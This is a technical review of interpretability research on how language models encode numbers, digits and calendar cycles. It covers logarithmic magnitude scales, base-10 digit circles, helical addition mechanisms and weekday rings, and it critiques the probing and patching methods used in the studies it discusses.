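AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They sampled numbers from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and had each model copy a number after three examples. They saved the hidden state just before the answer and projected all the states onto their first principal component. Then they estimated the ratio of each gap between neighboring group averages to the previous gap. This ratio would be 10 if the numbers were spaced evenly and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically.

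Larger numbers have more tokens, which could confound the results, so they repeated the procedure with random letter strings of matching length. They also tried partial least squares, which, like a probe, uses the true values to choose its direction. In this table, "order" is the rank correlation between position and true value.

| Model | Order, numbers | Gap ratio, numbers | Order, letters | Gap ratio, letters | Gap ratio, numbers, using true values |
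|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

When the method doesn't use the true values, every ratio is far closer to 1 than to 10. Using them raises the ratios, because the method then picks a direction that matches the raw numbers, which stretches the upper end. The letter strings make the result less clear-cut than AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest. In Pythia, they line up almost as well as numbers do and with the same compression, so length could explain much of the pattern there. In Llama-2 and GPT-2, they don't line up, which is better evidence of a scale for numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the order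 is so poor that the ratio means little.

Models' similarity ratings also fit a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. On average, logarithmic distance and the number of digits one would have to edit to turn one integer into the other together explained 73% of the variation in ratings. Replacing logarithmic distance with ordinary numerical distance reduced this to 57%.

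Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between hidden states directly. The study used 26 values from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences such as "The number 47 is a quantity", and averaged the five hidden states for each value. Cacioli measured the distance between the averaged hidden states for each of the 325 pairs of values, then compared the ranking of these distances with the rankings predicted by even spacing, |n₁ − n₂|, and logarithmic spacing, |log n₁ − log n₂|. Even spacing would put 100 and 1,000 a hundred times as far apart as 1 and 10, while logarithmic spacing would make the two distances equal.

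At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation was .93 to .96 for logarithmic distance and .51 to .69 for ordinary distance. Logarithmic distance also had the higher correlation at all 16 layers in the upper half of the model, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Because the 325 distances involve only 26 numbers and are not independent, Cacioli tested significance by shuffling the numbers' labels. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern with lower correlations, no higher than .79 at most layers. Digit count alone explained 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for log-magnitude. A set of 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency showed no such gradient.

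Cacioli found the same pattern for durations and lengths, but that evidence is weaker. The durations ranged from a second to a year and were given in different units. A duration's hidden state was closer to those of other durations in the same unit than to that of the same duration in a different unit. Some of the apparent scale may therefore be the order of the units.

Cacioli tries to reconcile these results with those of Zhu and colleagues by arguing that the scale is logarithmic as a whole but smooth enough for a linear probe to recover values. This argument holds for probes fitted to raw numbers over a short range. Between 900 and 1,000, for instance, logarithmic gaps shrink by only about 10%, so the scale is nearly even. But the results of Zhu and colleagues needed little reconciling, because a probe that reads log₂ is what one would expect from a logarithmic scale. Cacioli says they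 found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but their paper doesn't report this. The distances are also limited as evidence. As Cacioli acknowledges, other smooth forms of compression would give similar correlations, and the model need not store a logarithm as a single quantity.

### The efficient-coding argument

Why should training on text produce a logarithmic scale? Cacioli borrows an argument from neuroscience called efficient coding. Suppose a system can distinguish only a limited number of positions on an internal scale. It makes the best use of them if each comes up equally often, so it should stretch the scale where inputs are common and squeeze it where they are rare. If p(n) is how often the number n occurs and s(n) is its position on the scale, then

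ds/dn ∝ p(n)

When p(n) is proportional to 1/n, s(n) is proportional to log n. A logarithmic scale would also explain Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size.

Cacioli counted six million mentions of integers from 1 to 1,000 in a collection of web pages and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n, citing theoretical work in which exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 give approximately logarithmic scales. Under the simple rule above, however, an exponent of 0.77 makes s grow as n^0.23, so the numbers from 1 to 10 take up 18% of the scale from 1 to 1,000, compared with a third on a logarithmic scale. The power that best fitted the models' distances was about 0.01, which gives an almost exactly logarithmic scale, so the models compress large numbers more than the rule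 predicts. Cacioli suggests that numbers are compressed because they share the hidden state with everything else the model represents.

The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody in this work trained a model on text with a different distribution of numbers to see whether the scale changed.

A follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), weakens the parallel with brains. In animals and people, the noise in the internal representation of a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity. Cacioli measured how much each number's hidden state varied across the five sentences and found that the variation shrank slightly as numbers grew, in all three models tested. The variation correlated strongly with how often each number occurs in text (rank correlation of about .84). Cacioli proposes that common numbers appear in more varied contexts, which spreads out their hidden states.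 Five fixed sentences are a crude measure of noise, but these results give no sign that limited capacity, which efficient coding assumes, shaped the models' scale.

### A perfect score from 26 numbers

Cacioli also fitted a ridge probe for log n to the 26 averaged hidden states, to get a direction for later interventions. The probe had an R² of 1 at every layer, but this isn't evidence that the hidden states encode log n, because the probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 values and Cacioli held out no numbers. The fit would have been just as good if Cacioli had shuffled the values, so that the hidden state for 1,000 had to give log 3.

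Cacioli notes that this problem made the score useless for choosing a layer, and instead required the first principal component of the 26 states, which is computed without the labels, to correlate with log n at above .80. Treating the five sentences separately would not have solved the problem, because 130 hidden states are still far fewer than 4,096 weights. The same number would also appear in both training and test data unless all five of its sentences stayed together. With so few items, the usable score comes from leave-one-out predictions, compared with the same procedure on shuffled labels.

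## Digit-by-digit and periodic codes for numbers

A magnitude probe can score well without finding a scale of size. Suppose a hidden state has thirty yes-or-no features for a number up to 999: ten for the hundreds digit, ten for the tens and ten for the units. A linear probe can weight each feature by the amount its digit adds to the number, so it reads 437 exactly, as 400 + 30 + 7. As with separate country features, the order comes entirely from the training labels. Even a predictor that uses only the hundreds digit, and answers with the middle of that hundred, has an R² of 0.99 on the integers from 0 to 999.

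### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes models make in addition. They asked Llama-3-8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas a model that added sizes on a noisy scale would usually miss by a little. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake on longer sums.

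They then fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. The probe's target for a digit t is a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so the ten digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. A linear map predicts this point from the hidden state of the number's last token, and the angle of the predicted point gives the digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Mistral has one token per digit, which might encourage a digit code. Llama has a single token for each integer up to 999, so it had to learn from text which digits "571" contains.

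When they repeated this in other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%. It was higher in base 5, perhaps because a number's last decimal digit determines its last digit in base 5. Treating the whole number as one of 2,000 points on a single circle worked less than 1% of the time, but this is a harsh comparison because ten points on a circle leave a margin of 18 degrees on either side, while 2,000 points leave 0.09 degrees. A model could represent a number's size fairly well and still fail. Bases 9 and 11 are better controls because their margins are close to those of base 10.

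The same probes, trained only on numerals, could also decode number words. At the best layer of Llama-3-8B, they correctly decoded 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they reversed the part of the number's hidden state that lies along one probe's two directions. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They also multiplied the reversed part by 19, about as far as they could go before the model stopped answering with numbers. The answer was exactly as intended 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half the answers were within one step of the intended digit. For the hundreds digit, a random number would come that close about 20% of the time, so the result is stronger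 for the tens and units. The model evidently uses the circles, but it may also have other copies of the number or may have passed on some of the information before layer 3.

A linear probe that predicts a number's value with an R² of 0.99 must be using more than digit circles. Because 9 is next to 0 on the circle, the best linear readout of a digit explains only 63% of the digit's variance, and the same limit applies to the value of the whole number. The probe could also be using a representation of the number's overall size or a second encoding of the digits.

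### A helix that adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a scale with circles. They modelled the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values, a itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods T:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

and C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. An ordinary probe predicts the number from the hidden state, whereas this fit predicts the hidden state from the number. With one period the formula describes a helix, since the point circles round as it moves along a line. With four periods it goes round four circles at once.

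They chose the periods after taking a Fourier transform of hidden states from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for the numbers 0 to 360. The transform measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. It had peaks at 2, 5 and 10, although the peak at 2 vanished when they used 361 numbers instead of 360. They added a period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

Addition on a circle is rotation. Take 37 + 45. On the circle of period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 45 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn and 72 degrees, the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle of period 100, 133.2 and 162 degrees make 295.2, the position of 82. This circle can't tell 82 from 182, so the model needs the line or a longer period for that. In coordinates, the rotation is

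cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other. A linear map can't do this, but a feed-forward block can approximate it. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the two helices to the last token, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication itself.

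They tested the fit by patching. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 45, and replaced the hidden state of "12" with the helix's prediction for 37. If the helix contains the information the model uses to add, the score for 82, the sum of 37 and 45, should rise. This table gives the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J. "Components" means the true hidden state reduced to nine principal components, and the polynomial also has nine terms.

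| Task | True hidden state | Helix | Circles, no line | Components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

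For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the true hidden state. The circles without the line had 82%, so the line contributed little. The result held for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. For division, multiplication and the equation, the nine components did better than the helix, so the hidden states must contain useful structure that the helix misses.

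Models may use circles because adding along a line is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their points on it. For sums up to 100, the point nearest the result was the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Levy and Geva argue similarly that a 1% error on a scale of size turns 120 into 121, while a 1% error in a digit's position is too small to change the digit.

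The account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model also uses other methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) has since described more of the mechanism in this model. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for the sum at every period up to 150 and could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, do the addition in clusters that each handle one period. When they overwrote the waves with those for a different sum, the answer tended to move to that sum, but they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal.

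### Which numbers get confused

Is 437 easier to confuse with 438 or with 447? On a scale of size, 438 is about ten times closer. On separate digit circles the two are tied, because each differs from 437 by one step in one digit. The helix gives a third answer. These are the angles between the numbers on each of its circles:

| Period | 437 to 438 | 437 to 447 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 0° |
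| 10 | 36° | 0° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 36° |

If all four circles were the same size, 438 would be almost four times as far from 437 as 447 is. In GPT-J the ratio should be smaller, because circles with longer periods tend to be larger and the line also separates 437 from 447.

GPT-J's errors in addition fit the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so a number 10 away from the right answer also gets a high score. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, which suggests that forgetting to carry a digit doesn't explain them.

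Levy and Geva asked Llama-3-8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. The model was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A scale of size could explain why pairs like 437 and 438 were harder on average than pairs like 437 and 447, but it doesn't fit the result for the hundreds, since those pairs should then have been the easiest.

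### Probes built from sine waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* presents a probe that uses wave-like patterns to read exact integers from the starting vectors of number tokens. The probe gives every integer from 0 to 999 a fixed list of sine and cosine values. It learns one matrix that compresses the token's vector and another that compresses these lists, then picks the integer whose list matches the vector best. Because the lists are fixed in advance, the probe can name integers it did not see in training. An ordinary classifier could not learn to do this, since each token has only one starting vector and an integer left out of training would have no examples.

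In Llama-3-1B, this probe misread only four of the thousand tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy on shuffled vectors was zero. Adjusting the four vectors until the probe read them correctly reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. Unlike the other models, OLMo-2-32B has little wave structure in its number vectors, and the probe read them poorly. OLMo-2-32B still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so good arithmetic doesn't require waves in the starting vectors.

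Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to hidden states in every layer, for numbers in ordinary sentences about time, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. Their probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave instead of fixing the frequencies in advance. Across six models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, it identified the exact integer more than 80% of the time in all but two cases. A probe trained with one layer excluded also identified integers from the excluded layer with close to 100% accuracy, unless that layer was near the beginning or end of the model.

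These scores show that the model encodes the value to the last digit. They don't show that it lacks a scale of size, because any pattern over a thousand integers, including a logarithmic curve, can be written as a sum of enough waves. The models' shared preference for the same few waves is more informative. When Štefánik and colleagues compared the starting vectors for numbers in eight models, the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them, while the vectors for other common tokens showed no such agreement.

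### Peaks without readable digits

A peak in the Fourier transform is weaker evidence than a working probe. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model tested, in static word vectors such as GloVe, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. The counts have these peaks because people write round numbers more often, but they contain no code for the last digit.

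The paper's theorem explains the gap. Each last digit has an average vector, taken over all the numbers that end in that digit. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics measures how far apart these ten averages are. If the power is zero, the averages coincide and no linear probe can identify the last digit better than chance. But high power doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed, because the vectors within each group may be spread out much more widely than the averages.

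An ordinary number line shows how this happens. From 0 to 999, the numbers ending in 3 average 498 and those ending in 7 average 502. The averages differ, but both groups are spread along the whole line, so a few cut-off points cannot separate them.

The researchers compared a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Both had about 300 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but a linear probe on its number vectors identified last digits no better than chance, compared with about 87% accuracy on the Transformer's vectors. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, made last digits readable from the LSTM's vectors too.

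The training text also mattered. This table shows how well the last digit can be read from the Transformer's vectors, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| Split into 64-token pieces | 72 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Split into 2-token pieces | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 29 |
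| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The peaks remained after all these changes, including the random draws, which kept only the overall frequency of each number. Whether the last digit can be read depends on the words around a number and on the other numbers nearby. Two kinds of static word vector trained on the same text scored 27 and 29, so simple co-occurrence accounts for part of the code. The training algorithm also affected the results. The Transformer scored 85 with an optimizer called Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, although Mamba-2, another architecture, did slightly better with AdamW.

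Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 were almost unreadable even in the best models, as expected if the models encode numbers by their decimal digits. In models trained only on addition, the periods also depended on the base in which the numbers were written. In base 15, the readable remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

### Numbers as strings

Similarity in spelling can look like similarity in size. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another, is 1 both for 437 and 438 and for 437 and 937. In the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from six models, logarithmic distance by itself explained 61% of the variation, and edit distance by itself explained 21%. Writing the numbers as int(437), which marks them as integers in code, lowered edit distance's share to 16%, while writing them as str(437), which marks them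 as text, raised it to 31%.

Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states while it compared two numbers. The probe for logarithmic distance correlated at .92 with its target, but also at .39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, because numbers close in size often share digits.

The mixture affects the models' decisions. When they needed a solution of 785 parts per million and had to choose between 685 and 791, some picked 685, which shares two digits with the target, although 791 is closer. On problems like this one, Llama-3.1-8B made the mistake 37% of the time, and 47% of the time with five-digit numbers, while GPT-4o almost never made it.

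### Telling a magnitude code from a digit code

In Cacioli's comparison, log-magnitude explained the distances between hidden states much better than digit count did. This is good evidence that the logarithmic pattern does not just reflect how many digits a number has. It is little evidence for or against digit circles, because 437, 438 and 937 all have the same digit count. The choice of numbers also hides any code for the last digit, because 16 of the 17 values from 10 upwards end in zero (the exception is 15). Cacioli planned to check for periodic structure only if the simple scales fitted badly, and they never did.

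A fairer version would use all the numbers from 100 to 999, so that digit count is constant:

1. For every pair, compute the logarithmic distance and the distance round the circle for the tens digit and for the units digit. (The hundreds digit follows size too closely to separate from it.)
2. Regress the distances between hidden states on all three together, and record how much R² falls when each is left out.
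3. Repeat with the numbers' labels shuffled, as Cacioli did, to test significance.

If a code represented only a number's size, the tens and units digits should add almost nothing. Matched pairs give a quick check on the result, because the step from 498 to 499 is almost the same size as the step from 499 to 500 but changes one digit instead of three.

The equivalent of a block holdout for a value probe is to leave out a digit, for example by fitting the probe without any number whose tens digit is 9 and then testing it on 497. If the model encodes size on a scale, the probe should still put 497 just below 500. If it encodes yes-or-no digit features, the probe has no weight for a 9 in the tens place and falls back on the average of the other digits, which is 4, so its prediction is about 50 too low. A digit circle gives the same result, because 9 lies between 8 and 0, which also average to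 4.

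## Circles for weekdays and months

To read the day of the week from hidden states, a researcher could give a linear probe the targets 1 to 7, from Monday to Sunday. The trouble comes between Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours but have numbers six apart. Suppose a model's hidden states for the seven days sit at equal distances round a circle and contain nothing else about the day. The probe has to build its prediction from the circle's two coordinates, so the prediction rises once and falls once on the way round. It can't drop from 7 to 1 in a single step. The best fit gives these values:

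| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Each day can be identified perfectly from the hidden states, but the probe assigns Wednesday's number to Monday and Friday's to Sunday. Its R² of 0.66 makes the days look as if they lie on an imprecise timeline.

A circular probe uses two targets,

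(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Levy and Geva used the same kind of probe for digits, with 10 in place of 7, and months need 12. Every day is now 51.4 degrees from both its neighbours. If the probe's output is (0.80, −0.45), the point lies at −29 degrees, or equivalently 331. Dividing by 51.4 gives 6.4, and the nearest day is Sunday. If the right answer was Monday, the probe missed by 29 degrees, a little over half a day. On the scale from 1 to 7, reading Sunday for Monday would count as an error of six days.

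Seven days, like Cacioli's 26 numbers, are few enough for a probe to fit almost any targets. A probe that uses five principal components of each day's average hidden state plus a constant will explain about five-sixths of the variance on average, even if the days' labels are shuffled. Finding the days in calendar order around a circle, in a plane chosen without the labels, is better evidence because that order is unlikely to appear by accident. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 different orders, counting mirror images as one, and twelve points in about 20 million.

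### Features that need two dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such planes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They questioned the common assumption that a language model represents each concept along a single direction. A pair of unrelated directions wouldn't refute it, so they needed a definition of a feature that cannot be split.

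They define a feature as a function that turns some inputs into a vector, such as two numbers for every token that names a day. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides the vector into parts a and b that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or if the feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Otherwise it is irreducible. They give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts, and a set of yes-or-no features for dog breeds as an example of a mixture. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to two values, however the axes are turned, which rules out independence, and no straight line contains more than two of the points, which rules out a mixture.

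Real hidden states rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. Both scores are purely statistical, so they don't depend on whether the model uses the feature or whether anything lies between the seven days.

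Engels and colleagues searched for such features using the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary elements are enough to represent a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point. Because training penalises each active element, an autoencoder tends instead to learn many elements that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers grouped elements with similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components.

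In GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 elements from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly 500 of the groups. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among all 1,000 groups by the two scores combined. In Mistral 7B, they looked through about 2,000 groups and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

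The years of a century also form a circle, even though a century doesn't repeat, so a circular arrangement need not mean that the model treats a quantity as a cycle. Feucht and colleagues note that recent work traces such shapes to the statistics of the training data.

### Calendar arithmetic and circular patching

Engels and colleagues then asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired every starting weekday or month with every offset up to one full cycle, and took the weekday or month with the highest score as the model's answer.

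| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so the circles alone are not enough. The two larger models failed when given the same kind of problem as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

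The published lists of answers show that the models fail in different ways. Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 were exactly one day or month too early. Either a rotation that stops slightly short or counting the starting day as the first would produce this pattern. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday mistakes, which looks more like a preference for those words than an arithmetic error.

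To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the token that names the day. They reduced the states from all the prompts to five principal components and fitted a circular probe. To change Monday to Thursday, they started from the average hidden state over all prompts and added only what was needed to move the probe's output to Thursday's point on the circle, without copying anything from a Thursday prompt. Starting from the average also removed any other representation of "Monday" in that state.

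In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this intervention affected the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than swapping all five components and leaving the rest of the state alone, probably because the rest still contained the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

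They also moved the point to other positions, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre of up to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle determined the answer.

In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane they had found by clustering, without weekday labels, worked nearly as well as one fitted to the prompts. They measured the score of the original answer minus that of the intended one, so lower is better. The average was −2.01 with the clustering plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they applied the same two planes to layer 6, the clustering plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted one gave 0.03. This suggests that part of the fitted plane's success was specific to layer 8.

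These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add two days by turning it two steps. A later layer could do the sum in some other way, using any code that identifies the starting day. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral after removing the parts of the hidden state that depended only on the starting day or the offset. They suggest that the model might use trigonometry, but the circle could also form after the model has computed the answer.

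### Rotation or ordinary addition

To find the month six months after August, a model could move halfway round the month circle. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second calculates 14, which is the same point as 2 on a month circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for such intermediate sums in Llama-3.1-8B.

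They first trained small subspaces of the hidden state to each hold one part of the question, using 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours. Putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should then change the answer to December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset worked on 93% to 99% of test pairs. Just after that block, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the answer had begun to work. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that block, where answers to ordinary addition problems also emerged.

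The swaps between tasks were more informative. When Feucht and colleagues put the answer part from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. It sometimes output 114, perhaps because calendar sums never have a hundreds digit. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. When they put the answer part from 6 + 8 into a month prompt, the model output February. Swaps from addition into month prompts succeeded about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without a swap. Feucht and colleagues had trained the subspaces on each task separately, so the training did not force swaps between tasks to work.

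The model does calendar sums with the same base-10 circles it uses for ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. Silencing the 28 neurons that do most of the adding in layer 18 reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays, for offsets up to one cycle. Probes trained only on addition could also steer calendar answers, again with the waves at ten times their normal size. The steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's summary of its own research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged waves.

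Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. Rotation should be no harder from November than from January, yet Llama was right on every month question whose sum was 12 or less and on only 55% of the others. Those others include offsets of up to 24 months. If offsets are limited to 12, their figures work out to about 67% for questions that pass the end of the year. But this evidence depends on the prompt. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, made only one mistake on the 144 questions about months in the study by Engels and colleagues, and 78 of those pass the end of the year.

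Weekdays fit less neatly than months because people don't agree on a first day. When Feucht and colleagues moved sums from weekday questions into addition prompts, the outputs were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. For steering, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and admit that this is messy. Silencing the neurons showed that the model uses its addition machinery for weekdays too, but didn't show which number it gives each day.

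These findings are compatible with the circular patching results. Feucht and colleagues also found weekday and month circles at the token that names the starting point. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to appear by layer 18. Llama-3.1-8B seems to use the circle to identify the starting month, then add in base 10 and convert the result back to a month. It is still unknown how it converts 14 to February, or whether Mistral works the same way.

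### Seven states or a continuous ring

A circular probe can return any angle, including one halfway between Sunday and Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that angles between days are meaningful. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the hidden states from layer 30 in the weekday plane. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next, as if the ring represented time continuously.

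In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B weekday questions, averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each correct answer, and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved the hidden state along the curve from Monday to Thursday in small steps, the probability shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, because the line cuts across the inside of the curve. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces. The curve scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93, with similar results for months.

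The days appear in order along this path because the researchers fitted the curve through them in that order. The evidence for continuity is the gradual change between neighbouring days. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that this gradual change comes from working so close to the output. At layer 28, the model turns the hidden state almost directly into scores for the next word, so a blend of two states gives a blend of two answers. They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2, at the weekday token of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved along this curve at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

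They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the hidden state about seven-eighths of the way through the model. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around the hidden states that real text produces. On the ring in Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The minima extended inward and outward from the ring, like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

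| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The map of spokes uses the measure in the last column. By that measure, the spokes are real but shallow in Llama and almost disappear in GPT-2 XL. The spokes may arise because the model's vocabulary contains seven weekday words and nothing in between. Blocking those words in the output weakened the pattern in Llama but didn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a naturally occurring state.

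Their test of clock time is more direct. In prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", an early hour shifted the weekday's hidden state towards the previous day and a late hour shifted it towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a day filled its share of the ring from midnight to midnight, the shifts would reach about 26 degrees on either side. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Engels and colleagues had no such control for their early and late phrases.

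The model represents the hour in a direction almost at right angles to the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this with prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

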